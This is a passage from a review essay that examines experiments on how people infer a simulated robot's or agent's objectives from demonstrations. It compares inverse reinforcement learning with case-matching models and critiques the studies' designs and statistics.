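The drawings suggest that the slider-distance scale is reversed. In the park where the robot walked straight across equal amounts of grass and rock, people drew almost perfectly direct paths (0.99) and were more confident than in any other park (4.24). Most of them probably thought the terrain didn't matter, yet the average slider distance was 1,434, which by Scalise's definition would mean they saw a strong preference.

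Even on a reversed scale, one pair of slider values looks wrong. When only a fifth of a straight path's tiles were on one of the terrains, the average slider value rose to 1,918, which would suggest that people had become surer the robot had no preference. But their ratio fell to 0.95 and their confidence to 3.50. The two slider values would make more sense the other way round, so they may have been swapped in print.

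### More confident and less accurate

After each drawing, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the robot would take that path. When the robot had a preference, compromise points raised confidence, although Li and colleagues had expected them to lower confidence as well as accuracy. With no inflection points, four compromise points lowered the ratio from 0.62 to 0.51 and raised confidence from 2.81 to 3.17. The same happened with two and four inflection points, and the overall rise in confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

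Li and colleagues suggest that people who had never seen the robot cross a rock weren't sure what it would do when it had to cross one. This is plausible, since half of every test park was rock. Seeing a crossing would remove that uncertainty, but it could also give people the false impression that the robot crosses rock readily, so they would draw worse paths with more confidence. The results are averages, though, so they don't show whether the same people became both more confident and less accurate.

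Slider distance, which was also meant to measure certainty, fell from 1,530 to 1,271 in the same comparison. People may have been less sure which terrain the robot preferred but more sure of the path they drew. We can see that accuracy and confidence moved in opposite directions only because Li and colleagues reported them separately. The driving study's confidence score does not separate them.

Confidence doesn't always mislead. When the robot had no preference, compromise points lowered both confidence and the ratio. Lee and colleagues also found that people became less confident as test items got harder and their accuracy fell. People could notice the difficulty in those test items, but the compromise points were in the example, and people may be worse at noticing that an example has misled them.

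## The treatment and grid study: people who match cases and people who infer goals

In the driving study and the park study, case matching could explain people's answers nearly as well as objective inference could. Lage and colleagues compared the two strategies directly. Using a computer model of each strategy, they chose examples to suit one model or the other and showed the examples to 147 people. The participants predicted what a simulated decision-maker, or *agent*, would do in nine situations not in the examples, then described how they had made their predictions.

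### A model that infers and a model that matches

The inference model is *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. It adds up how much of each feature the agent collects in the examples, then finds weights that would lead an agent to collect the same totals. For example, when the grass-and-rock robot walks around its rock, the totals are three grass tiles and no rock tiles. Many sets of weights usually fit, so the model chooses among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible beyond what the totals require. Lage and colleagues note that this is the same computation as for the probabilistic observer in the driving study who judges trajectories by their reward. The model then uses the weights to compute the best action in every state.

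The matching model is a *Gaussian random field*. It treats every state as a point in a network and links states more strongly the more similar they are. The example states keep the action the agent took there, and every other state takes a weighted average of the states it resembles:

p(a | s) = Σ v(s, s′) · p(a | s′) / Σ v(s, s′)

Here p(a | s) is the support for action a in state s, v(s, s′) is the similarity between two states, and the sums run over all the other states s′. If a tile is twice as similar to an example of going left as to an example of going up, and resembles nothing else, left gets two thirds of the support and up gets one third. Since the average also includes states without their own examples, support for an action can spread from one state to the next through the network. The model doesn't use any information about where an action leads.

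In the grid task, two tiles are similar if they have the same colour and their neighbours have the same colours. The matching model cannot distinguish two such tiles, even when they lie on opposite sides of the agent's destination and the agent goes left from one and right from the other.

### Examples that pin down the objective

Lage and colleagues chose examples for the inference model using an algorithm from Brown and Niekum's *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The exact weights can't be determined from a policy, so the algorithm chooses examples to identify the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*, the set of all weights under which that policy is optimal.

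Each choice the agent makes puts a limit on the weights. Suppose the policy takes action a in state s, where it could have taken b. Let μ(s, a) be the feature totals the agent can expect if it takes a and follows its policy from then on, with later steps counting for less. Then a is at least as good as b exactly when

θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

This inequality divides the space of possible weights in two, and the side that satisfies it is called a *half-space*. The equivalence class contains the weights that satisfy the inequality for every state and every alternative action. For the grass-and-rock robot's detour, with totals of (3, 0) against (0, 1), the inequality again requires r to be at least 3.

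Brown and Niekum work through a grid with two rows of three cells. The goal is in the top left corner, the cell next to it is grey, and the others are white. An agent that starts in the top right corner walks down and around the grey cell, taking four moves instead of two. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, this is the best path only if

(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) · θ_white ≥ θ_grey, or 2.539 · θ_white ≥ θ_grey

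White cells can't have a positive weight, or the agent would wander collecting reward instead of finishing. So the penalty for entering the grey cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for entering a white one. These two limits define the class, and a single example from the top right corner establishes both. If the path through grey is no shorter than the path around it, an example from that cell shows only that grey is no better than white.

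The algorithm lists all the limits and discards any that follow from the others. It then repeatedly picks the trajectory that establishes the most remaining limits. Lage and colleagues fixed the number of examples in advance, so their version stopped when it reached that number, even if some limits were still missing, and added random trajectories if it had picked too few. Later teaching studies, including *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), build on attempts to adapt the algorithm to human learners.

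A learner who ends up with almost any weights in the class is guaranteed to earn as much reward as the agent, but only in the grid in question. In the six-cell grid, the policy is the same whether the penalty for a grey cell is 3 or 20 times that for a white one. In a grid where the way around is longer, those two penalties could lead to different routes. Even a perfect student of these examples may therefore not know the objective precisely enough to predict the agent's route in another grid.

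For the matching model, Lage and colleagues chose examples one state at a time, each time picking the state that left the model with the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states. These *matching-oriented* examples are separate states, while the *goal-oriented* examples chosen for the inference model are short trajectories.

### Nine predictions in one of two tasks

In the treatment task, the agent treats a simulated HIV patient. At each step it looks at six measurements and gives drug A, drug B, both or neither. Participants saw the measurements as bar charts, with disguised names for the disease, drugs and measurements. They got 12 examples, either separate or in sequences of three.

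In the grid task, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid of tiles in five colours, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100. It can move in four directions or stop. Participants knew that the agent's choices depended only on colour, but had to work out which colours were worth more. They saw 24 example actions as arrows on the full grid, either on separate tiles or as six trajectories of four.

Lage and colleagues recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and gave each person one task and one kind of example, with 35 to 39 people in each of the four groups. Participants passed a quiz on the instructions, practised on three predictions and then made the nine that counted. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so people who matched cases didn't have to remember them.

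Lage and colleagues also ran both models on the nine test items for each task. The table shows the proportion of right answers.

| Task | Examples | Matching model | Inference model | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | matching-oriented | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Treatment | goal-oriented | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Grid | matching-oriented | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
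| Grid | goal-oriented | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Given the goal-oriented examples in the grid task, the inference model gets all nine items right and the matching model gets one. The models disagree on the other eight, so those items are diagnostic. In the other three conditions, the gap between the models' scores means that they disagree on at least five items in the grid task with matching-oriented examples, at least four in the treatment task with goal-oriented examples, and at least three in the treatment task with matching-oriented examples.

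The researchers had to select the items to get such large gaps. Across all the treatment states not shown in the goal-oriented examples, the matching model was right 76 per cent of the time and the inference model 91 per cent. A random sample of those states would have contained mostly items that both models get right, like the two rocks in a row in item (b).

The choice of examples also matters. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) report simulations in which each model did badly in the grid when given examples chosen for the other. In the treatment task, some sets of examples worked fairly well for both models, so a person who saw examples like those could do well with either strategy.

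### Treatment: most people matched

In the treatment task, 78 per cent of participants described some form of case matching, such as looking for the most similar bar chart and copying its treatment. Only one person described anything like an objective, saying that drug A was for lowering some measurements and raising another.

The scores support these descriptions. When the examples are goal-oriented rather than matching-oriented, the matching model's score falls from 0.67 to 0.33 and the inference model's rises from 0.33 to 0.78. People's scores fell from 0.45 to 0.33, a statistically significant drop (p < 0.001). If most people had been inferring the objective the way the model does, their scores should have risen. This comparison is some of the best evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on what anyone said about their strategy. But it uses only one set of examples of each kind,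 so a peculiarity of either set could have contributed to the difference.

But the task gave people little chance to infer anything. Planning a treatment requires knowing how each drug changes the six measurements, and participants could learn this only from a few short sequences, if they saw sequences at all. One complained of not knowing whether a high bar was good or bad. Lage and colleagues had chosen the task partly because they expected its complexity to discourage inference. The result shows that people fall back on matching when they can't work out the consequences of an action, but it doesn't show that they prefer matching in tasks they understand better.

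### Grid: a minority who saw the goal

In the grid, people scored 0.38 with matching-oriented examples and 0.37 with goal-oriented ones. The reported p-value is 0.24, but the test is listed with 37 people who saw goal-oriented examples, and the study had 39. With 39 people, the reported test statistic gives a two-tailed p of about 0.49, and a one-tailed test would give 0.24. Neither p-value is a sign of a difference between the two kinds of examples.

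These averages combine groups of people who scored very differently. Twenty participants, or 27 per cent, described inferring a goal, typically that the agent was taking the shortest path to a blue tile. They averaged 0.66, or about six right answers out of nine. The 11 people whom Lage and colleagues counted as case matchers averaged 0.27. The reported test statistic implies an 85 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who described a goal scored higher than a randomly chosen case matcher, counting ties as half.

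The other 44 people gave descriptions too vague to classify. They must also have averaged about 0.27, since the overall average was about 0.375. So about a quarter of the participants had worked out something that helped them a lot, and the rest did only slightly better than chance.

Six right answers are hard to get without using a goal. A person guessing among five actions gets six or more right about 0.3 per cent of the time. With the goal-oriented examples, anyone who got six right must have correctly answered at least five of the eight items that the matching model gets wrong. So most of the people who described a goal probably used one to choose their answers.

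They may have known much less than the full objective, though. Blue was presumably the colour worth 100, since the agent stopped there. If the agent collects 100 for every step it stays on blue, and each step counts 0.95 times as much as the one before (the discount used in the study), staying forever is worth 100/(1 − 0.95) = 2,000. Suppose a single −100 tile lies between the agent and a blue tile. Walking straight over it yields −95 + 1,805 = 1,710. A path that is two steps longer and uses only tiles worth 10 yields about 27 + 1,629 = 1,656. The agent would therefore cross the worst colour in the grid to reach blue two steps sooner. A person could predict much of its behaviour from blue's weight alone, without knowing the other four. Those matter mainly when two paths to blue are equally short, or when several bad tiles lie in a row.

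This could also explain why the people who described a goal did no better with the goal-oriented examples. The inference model has to estimate all five weights, and it goes from two right answers to nine when it gets the examples chosen for it. A person who starts out expecting the agent to have a single destination only needs to notice where it stops, which both kinds of example could show.

The scoring makes it hard to tell how much more these people knew. Lage and colleagues scored their models by both accuracy and lost reward, but scored people only by accuracy. A participant who picks the wrong one of two equally short paths to blue loses as many points as one who sends the agent in the opposite direction. If the participants' mistakes had lost little reward, that would suggest they knew the goal and were unsure only about the less important colours.

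### How much to trust people's descriptions

The difference between 0.66 and 0.27 depends on sorting people by the descriptions they wrote after making their predictions. One researcher classified the descriptions and a second checked the first's work, which is weaker than having two people classify them independently. The researchers don't say whether either knew the participants' scores.

The answers were difficult to sort, as the full list in the appendix shows. The researchers left 41 of the 75 grid answers unclassified. In one of these, a participant said they had followed the closest tile with an arrow in the same row or column, which sounds like case matching. Another participant said they had looked at which colours the agent preferred to move towards, which sounds like inferring an objective. The appendix also lists 14 people as matchers, but the comparison of scores includes only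 11, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Some people may have used more than one strategy. One participant wrote that they first tried to do something similar to the examples and ranked the colours the second time, apparently meaning the practice round and the main test. Anyone who changed strategy partway through the nine predictions would be just as hard to classify.

Self-reports of this kind can be informative. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to choose between options with several attributes and then report how they had chosen. They compared the reports with models fitted to the choices. Accuracy varied substantially, but people were often highly accurate. But those participants were describing how they made their own choices, and it may be harder to describe how one predicted someone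 else's.

Even if every description were accurate, inferring a goal might not have caused the higher scores. People who pay more attention, or are better at puzzles, may be more likely both to notice the goal and to answer correctly. Someone who was rushing might copy nearby arrows and also misread the grid. An experimenter could separate these explanations by including several items that both strategies get right. Carelessness should lower scores on those items too, while a difference in strategy should mostly affect items where the strategies give different answers. With goal-oriented examples, the grid test has only one item that both strategies get right, so it can't provide this comparison.

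The matchers' low scores are puzzling in another way. Of the 14 people classified as matchers in the appendix, ten had seen the matching-oriented examples. The matching model gets seven out of nine with those examples, but the matchers whose scores the researchers report averaged between two and three. They evidently judged similarity differently from the model. Some went by the tile's colour alone, some by the most common direction of nearby arrows, and some by the most frequent action for a colour. An item that is diagnostic for the model's kind of matching may therefore not be diagnostic for theirs.

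The researchers could have classified people by their predictions instead of their descriptions. Each participant gave nine answers, and both models predict each one. A person who gives the matching model's wrong answers is probably matching in a similar way, while a person whose wrong answers fit neither model is doing something else. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* takes a similar approach with people who watched others choose between slot machines. For the comparison to be fair, the matching model has to be one that people might plausibly use. In one condition of the slot machine study, the person being watched had opposite preferences to the participant, so simply copying the choices would have led to the worst outcomes. The imitation model in that study has an extra parameter for how similar the two people's preferences were, which lets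 it reverse what it copies.

A later extension of this work, *PPS* (2024) by Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, estimates what a person expects a robot to do from their predictions rather than their self-reports. Qian and colleagues found that people often don't understand a robot's behaviour well enough to describe it, and descriptions are also hard to translate into probabilities. Their method keeps a list of policies that the person might attribute to the robot. In each short quiz, the person predicts what the robot will do in the state where the answer should best distinguish between these policies, and the method then updates its estimate. Because the candidates are policies, the estimate doesn't by itself show whether the person formed those expectations by inferring an objective or by matching examples.

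### New tiles in a familiar grid

Every grid item asked about a tile in the same grid as the examples, with the blue tiles in the same places. A participant could see where the arrows led and send the agent there from the new tile, without connecting the destination to its colour. Some participants thought in terms of location. One believed the agent was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although the instructions said only colour mattered.

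That person had inferred a goal but based it on the wrong feature. If a blue tile were near the centre, the belief would produce many right answers in this grid but fail once the blue tiles moved. The nine items can therefore show that a person is using a destination to predict new actions, which the matching model can't do, but not whether the person would recognize the same objective in a different layout.

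## The changed-layout study: the same objective in a new world

In a small study presented as a conference poster in August 2024, Ibs and colleagues tested whether people recognize the same objective in a different layout. Seventeen people saw five of a robot's routes through a grid of tiles. They then steered the robot themselves, both through that grid and through another with the same kinds of tile in different places.

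### Moving the tiles

In the study, the robot is on a foreign planet and has to reach a target area to collect a sample. The planet is a grid of 7 × 5 tiles. An ordinary grey tile has a reward of −1, which represents fuel use, a target tile has a reward of 100, and the rest have rewards between −1 and −20. A tile's reward depends only on how it looks. Participants didn't know which kinds of tile had low rewards or which kind was the target. They had to work this out from the five examples, which showed the best routes to a target tile from five starting points.

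Participants had to steer the robot to a target while incurring as small a penalty as they could. In each of 32 trials, they did this first in the grid from the examples and then in the rearranged one, with the examples on the screen both times. From trial to trial, Ibs and colleagues varied how many kinds of tile there were, how many tiles weren't grey, and how many kinds had the same penalty as grey. They used the same inference model and matching model as Lage and colleagues, and chose each trial's examples to suit one model or the other.

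A person can navigate the original grid well without knowing any tile's reward, by going to the nearest tile on one of the five routes and following that route to the target. In the rearranged grid, the old routes may cross low-reward tiles and end far from the target. Only the link between a tile's appearance and its reward stays the same.

Rearranging the tiles also makes the two models disagree. Suppose the target is on the right in the examples, and the robot crosses open grey ground by moving right. The matching model treats every grey tile surrounded by grey alike, so it still predicts "right" on those tiles when the target is on the left in the new grid. The inference model predicts "left" because it has assigned a high reward to the target's appearance. Ibs and colleagues could therefore start people on tiles where the models predicted different moves, which made the first move a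 diagnostic item.

To steer well here, a person needs to know how much fuel each tile uses as well as which tile is the target. In Lage and colleagues' grid, the reward for staying on blue was so large that the other colours rarely mattered. Here, every route that ends at a target collects the same reward of 100, so the best route is the one that uses the least fuel. If a tile that uses 12 units lies on the straight line to the target, and going around it means crossing three grey tiles that use 3 units in total, a person who heads straight for the target wastes 9 units.

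But a rough idea of the penalties is often enough, as with the first robot's detour around its rock. A person who can't tell a penalty of 5 from a penalty of 20 will still choose the right route here. Steering well in the new grid shows that someone has learned which tiles to avoid, but it is much weaker evidence that they know how bad each one is.

### Scoring a path by its likelihood

Ibs and colleagues compared each person's whole path with the two models. Each model gives a probability for every possible move from every tile. Multiplying the probabilities of the moves a person actually made gives the *likelihood* of the path under that model:

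P(path | model) = p(a₁ | s₁) · p(a₂ | s₂) · … · p(a_T | s_T)

Here a₁ is the move the person made from the first tile, s₁, and T is the number of moves. The model with the higher likelihood fits the path better. Likelihoods quickly become tiny as moves are multiplied together, so researchers usually report the negative logarithm, where lower is better.

This method uses every move and doesn't rely on people's descriptions of their own strategies. But the likelihood depends on how much probability a model gives its top move, as well as on which move that is. Suppose the inference model always gives its top move a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other three directions, while the matching model gives its top move 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. The table shows the results for three paths of six moves.

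| Moves the inference model favours | Moves the matching model favours | Likelihood under inference | Likelihood under matching | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.53 | 0.0005 | inference |
| 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.020 | 0.0041 | inference |
| 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.00003 | 0.00026 | matching |

The second path is assigned to the inference model even though the matching model favours every move in it. The third path could come from a confused person moving almost at random. It is assigned to the matching model, which favours only two of the moves, because the inference model gives very high probability to other moves at the three steps it gets wrong.

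These probabilities are made up, but the problem could affect the real comparison. For each tile, the matching model produces a score for each direction, and Ibs and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities with a *softmax* function. The steeper the softmax, the more probability it gives the highest-scoring direction. The paper doesn't report how steep theirs was or whether they adjusted it to fit people's moves, so some of the difference between the models could come from this conversion.

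### Nineteen paths out of 224

People made about the same proportion of suboptimal moves in both grids, and the inference model generally fitted their paths better than the matching model did. The matching model fitted better for only 19 of the 224 paths (8 per cent) through rearranged grids. In Lage and colleagues' grid task, by contrast, only a minority of people described inferring a goal. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Ibs and colleagues told people that there was a target to reach and fuel to save, while Lage and colleagues left people to discover that the agent had a destination.

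People performed about as well on the second grid as on the first, as we would expect if they had learned the costs. But everyone steered through the original grid first, so practice could have made up for any drop in performance caused by the new layout. Half the participants should have started with the rearranged grid. With only 17 people and no reported statistical test, the study could also have missed a moderate drop.

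Seventeen people doing 32 trials each should give 544 paths through rearranged grids, but the paper analyses 224 and doesn't explain why. Paths by the same person also aren't independent evidence, since one person who matched cases throughout could have produced all 19 exceptions.

Sixteen of the 19 paths came from trials with more than seven features. Ibs and colleagues suggest that people may prefer matching when there are many features and the examples are not informative enough for one of the strategies. People may also lose track of so many kinds of tile, and the path of someone who has lost track can fit the matching model better, as in the third row of the table. It would help to know how many of the 224 paths came from these trials. If half did, matching fitted better for 14 per cent of them and 3 per cent of the others.

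The matching model was also a weak alternative. It made more suboptimal moves than people did even in the original grid, where copying should work best. It also did worse there than in the rearranged grid, although the paper's discussion assumes the opposite when it explains why people had no reason to match. A person who copied by following the nearest route would probably have done well in the original grid, but the model ignores location. In the rearranged grid, a person could keep to the kinds of tile the robot had walked on and avoid the kinds it had gone around. That rule is somewhere between matching and a crude belief about the objective, and neither model represents it.

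Later work by the same group gives a more mixed picture. In the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Strategies and Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Ibs (2026) examined people's decisions and eye movements as they learned from examples. Ibs reports that people shift between full inference and more approximate or biased strategies, depending on how complex the environment is and how much information they have. In *Gaze Reveals How Task Demands Shape Learning from Demonstrations*, Ibs, Tegtmeier and Rothkopf (2026) also studied where people look for information in a navigation game.

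### Steering well is not predicting the robot

Participants had to steer the robot well, not predict what it would do. Since the robot in the examples always took the best route, the best path is also the correct prediction. But a person can find that path for reasons unrelated to the robot.

Suppose the new grid contains a purple tile, and the examples don't show the penalty for crossing it. A cautious person steers around it, because a short detour over grey tiles carries a smaller penalty than purple might at worst. If the purple penalty turns out to be 20, they have taken exactly the robot's route and appear to have known the penalty. But if someone had asked them to predict what the robot would do, they should have said that they had no idea.

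The instructions also told participants that the robot was trying to save fuel, so they only had to learn how much fuel different choices used. People who watch an unfamiliar robot would first have to work out whether it is trying to save fuel at all. Participants had the same objective as the robot, so the task doesn't test whether people can distinguish a robot's objective from their own.

### Learning from an agent with opposite tastes

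An experiment can separate the two aims by having people learn from someone whose preferences differ from their own. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017), Sven Collette and colleagues did this, analysing data from 43 people who lay in a brain scanner and watched an agent choose between slot machines. Three machines dispensed the same three foods with different probabilities. The participants never saw which food came out, but they knew the agent did.

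Each participant watched two agents make 100 choices each, and made 50 choices of their own in between. One agent had food preferences similar to the participant's, and the other had opposite preferences. At the end, participants received a food from the machine they had picked in one randomly selected trial, so they had a reason to find the machine that suited them.

People can't have simply copied the agent, because they picked their own best machine about as often after watching the agent with opposite tastes as after watching the similar one. Their choices also didn't fit a strategy of reversing what the agent did. Reversing swaps the best and worst machines and leaves the middle one where it was, but with the opposite agent, people picked the middle machine less often and the worst one more often.

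Collette and colleagues then compared models by likelihood, as Ibs and colleagues later did, but fitted each model to each person first. They searched for the parameter values that made the person's own choices most likely. A model with more parameters can fit almost anything, so they used a score that penalizes them, the *Bayesian information criterion*:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach. A lower score is better. With 50 choices, ln(n) is about 3.9, so an extra parameter has to raise ln(L) by about 2 to improve the score. The inverse reinforcement learning model scored lower than the imitation model for almost every participant, even though the imitation model could reverse the agent's choices.

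They also checked that the comparison could tell the models apart. They generated artificial choices from each model, fitted both models to them, and confirmed that the comparison favored the model that had generated the choices. Ibs and colleagues report no such check. It would have shown whether their method classifies a simulated matcher's paths as matching. The second row of the table suggests it might not.

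Some of the inverse model's advantage may come from describing people's own tastes better, so the check doesn't show that the model is right about how people think. When reviewers asked why the two models differed mainly on the middle machine, Collette and colleagues explained that people vary in how much they like their middle food. The inverse model's free parameters can adapt to this variation, while the imitation model can only mirror or reverse the agent's choices.

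The study also differs from watching a robot in what people have to infer. Participants had already learned each agent's food preferences and used them to infer what the machines dispensed, whereas a person watching a robot can usually see the surroundings and has to infer the preferences. So the study is good evidence that people can infer a hidden cause from an agent's choices, but that cause was part of the environment, not the agent's preferences.

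Participants also didn't face a new situation, since they chose among the same three machines they had watched the agent use. Collette and colleagues argue that someone who knows what each machine dispenses could also choose correctly between machines they had never seen paired, while an imitator wouldn't know which to choose, but they didn't test this.

In a follow-up, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), Charpentier and colleagues studied when people repeat another person's choices and when they infer that person's goals. In two brain-imaging studies, the second a pre-registered replication of the first, people relied more on whichever strategy was more reliable at the time. If that also holds for people watching robots, a study's result will depend heavily on how well each strategy works in its task.

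### Trusting an agent with the same rewards

In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) did give people new options. They recruited 150 people online to play a game in which each player scored points by collecting one coloured gem per level. Players first watched two simulated agents choose among gems whose values the players knew. The gems had the same values for one agent as for the player, and different values for the other agent.

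In the next two levels, 72 of the players could see which way each agent had gone but not where the gems were. In each level, 63 of them followed the agent that shared their values. In the two levels after that, every gem was a new colour of unknown value. Fifty players followed the same agent in the first of these levels and 55 in the second, well above the 36 expected by chance.

The other 78 players had to make a longer inference. They watched two new agents, one of which chose the same gems as the agent that shared their values. When these players had to choose among gems of unknown value, 52 followed that new agent, but only 41 did in the final level, which is close to chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some players were curious about the gem they hadn't picked the previous time.

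So people do carry a judgement about an agent's rewards over to new options, but that judgement can involve much less than a belief about an objective. Players couldn't have learned from any example how much the agent valued a new colour, and they didn't have to predict its choice, because they saw it before making their own. They only needed to believe that the agent wanted what they wanted, or just that its choices had suited them so far.

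Taylor-Davies and colleagues point out that players may also have thought both agents wanted the same gems and one was better at getting them, although the instructions said the agents were equally capable. Many players may have followed no strategy. Fifty-three mentioned choosing at random, and only 16 of the 78 players who met new agents described transferring their trust from an old agent to the new one that resembled it.

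Players in the study copied an agent's path, but they chose which agent to copy by inferring what it valued. So an experimenter who sees someone copying can't conclude that the person has no belief about the agent's objective.

### Learners that never infer a goal

In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) suggest that learners can adapt to a changed world without inferring anyone's goals. They simulated learners that watch an expert and use only simple cues from its behaviour. Many of these learners still did well when the rewards or starting points changed.

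The learners move around a 10 × 10 grid with walls. Four places on the grid have rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and every move that doesn't earn a positive reward subtracts 1. An episode ends when the learner finds a positive reward or has made 40 moves. The expert is present for the first ten episodes, and the learner is alone for the next ten.

One group of learners uses *value shaping*. Such a learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the reward that will follow. Whenever the expert takes an action, the learner adds a bonus κ to it:

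Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ

This rule comes from *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020), which studied people. Another group uses *decision biasing*, which makes a learner more likely to move towards the expert. Neither rule involves guessing why the expert acts as it does. Within each group, half the learner types also build a map of where each action leads. Between real moves, they replay remembered moves on this map to update their values.

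In one experiment, Keßler and colleagues swapped the rewards of two places when the expert left. In another, they moved the starting points one tile towards the corners. The learners with maps recovered from both changes. After the starting points moved, those that had watched the expert kept their lead over those that had learned alone. The performance of the decision-biased learners without a map collapsed as soon as the expert left, even when nothing else changed.

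On this evidence, someone who performs well in a changed world may only have copied an expert and planned sensibly. But the simulated learners also collected rewards themselves, both alongside the expert and after it had left, and updated their values each time. A person who only watches a robot gets no such feedback.

Learners need this feedback after the swap. They can't infer from the expert's earlier behavior that the 75 has moved, so they have to go there and find out. Performance dropped for nearly all learners right after the swap and then recovered for those with maps, which is consistent with learning from experience. Even a perfect observer who had inferred the expert's objective would have gone to the old place first. Ibs and colleagues changed the map but kept the rewards. This experiment does the reverse, so it provides little evidence about whether a belief about an unchanged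 objective transfers.

The swap is also a fairly mild change. Three of the six possible swaps among the four places leave the 75 where it was, so in about half of the simulations a learner could keep going to the same place and still collect the highest reward.

The experiment with new starting points is closer to a test of transfer, because the rewards stay the same. Most of the learners that had watched the expert did slightly worse at first, then quickly recovered. The small initial drop suggests that a learner can cope with a new starting point without inferring a goal. But the new starting points were only one tile away, in a grid the learners had already explored for ten episodes. This is similar to asking about a new tile in a familiar grid, as Lage and colleagues did.

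These learners would have trouble with Ibs and colleagues' rearranged grids. They learn values for locations, so moving the tiles would make the values wrong, and they can't carry over what a kind of tile is worth. Keßler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't change the walls, include a learner that infers goals, or test people. A more direct test of their argument would remove the learners' own rewards and stop them updating once the expert leaves. A value-shaping learner would then have only the bonuses on the expert's actions. With a map, it might return to the expert's route from nearby, but it would have no information about what was at the end.

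Their argument does apply to studies in which people get feedback as they act. Ibs and colleagues don't say whether participants saw how much fuel they had used. If participants did see this, they could have learned how much fuel different tiles take by steering through the original grid, which always came first, rather than from the robot. They could then have used that knowledge in the rearranged grid.

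## The counterfactual-teaching studies: tests graded by difficulty

In the rearranged grids, people could often steer well with only a rough idea of the penalties. To find out how precise people's beliefs are, an experimenter also needs test items that people with a rough idea will get wrong. Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University built such tests for *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They showed 216 people examples of three simulated robots' behaviour, then asked them to predict each robot's full path in six new environments, two easy, two medium and two hard. The researchers also tried a new way of choosing the examples, looking for behaviour the learner would not expect.

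### Examples that contradict the learner

One of the robots delivers a package across a small grid. Its objective has three features, with a weight of −1 for each action, −3 for mud and 3.5 for recharging its battery. Suppose the learner knows only that actions carry a penalty. In the first example, the robot takes two extra actions to go around a patch of mud. If the penalty for mud were less than 2, the robot would have gone straight through, so the learner can tell that the penalty is at least 2, but not how much larger it is.

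The second example has two patches of mud, and avoiding both takes four extra actions. A learner who has just seen the robot avoid mud may well expect another detour. Instead, the robot goes through, because the penalty for crossing the mud is 3 and the penalty for the detour is 4. (The direct path must cross only one patch, since crossing both would carry a penalty of 6.) The learner now knows that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4. The detour the learner expected is a *counterfactual*, a path the robot could have taken but didn't.

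To find such examples, the algorithm keeps a model of the weights the learner might still believe the robot has. It samples from these weights and computes the path a robot with each sampled set would take in every available environment. Wherever that path differs from the real robot's, the difference in feature totals limits the possible weights, as in Brown and Niekum's method. In the second example, the robot's path has one more mud tile and four fewer actions than the expected path, so the penalty for a mud tile can be at most 4. The algorithm picks the environment that would rule out the largest share of the learner's remaining beliefs, updates its model and repeats.

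For comparison, half the participants saw examples chosen by an older method, which considers only paths on which the robot takes one wrong action and then does the best it can. In the second example, one such path starts to go around the mud and then crosses it anyway. No set of weights makes this the best path, so a person is unlikely to expect it.

Within each half, one group also saw the features introduced in steps. Their examples covered mud and actions first, then recharging and actions, and finally all three. Each step needed at least two features, because behaviour only shows how features trade off against each other.

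The second example works much like item (a) in the first section, which was a poor test but makes an excellent second example. It also gives a case matcher a crossing to remember along with the detour, much as the driving study did by covering every strategy.

### Showing a task and doing it

The delivery robot always takes its best path, and the algorithm chooses only where people watch it. Human teachers also change the path itself, as Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, found in two experiments. They model a teacher who chooses a trajectory j by how strongly it would lead an observer to the true objective R:

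P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The probability on the right is the one an observer would assign by applying Bayes' rule and assuming that the teacher is simply doing the task. A larger α makes the teacher favour the most informative trajectories more strongly.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner where the reward was. For the two goals where the model predicts a difference, people showing a partner took the less ambiguous approach in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the goal.

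In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. The demonstrators revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task.

A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the weights more accurately from the showing paths. But Ho and colleagues had built in the assumption that only the goal could have a positive weight. Without that assumption, the algorithm might have given orange a positive weight when someone stepped back and forth over orange tiles. A person who doesn't realize they are being taught could likewise conclude that orange is worth collecting, and would then expect the robot to seek it out in new places.

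The delivery robot never takes a worse path to teach people something, so its examples don't carry this risk. But they are still much more informative than what a person would see by working near the robot for a day. High scores after such examples show what people can learn from a good teacher, and people who just watch the robot at work will probably learn less. Participants who realize that someone chose the examples may also infer more from them. For example, they may reason that a good teacher would have shown a longer detour if the robot were willing to make one. Ho and colleagues leave open whether observers can use a teacher's intentions this way.

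### Grading the test items

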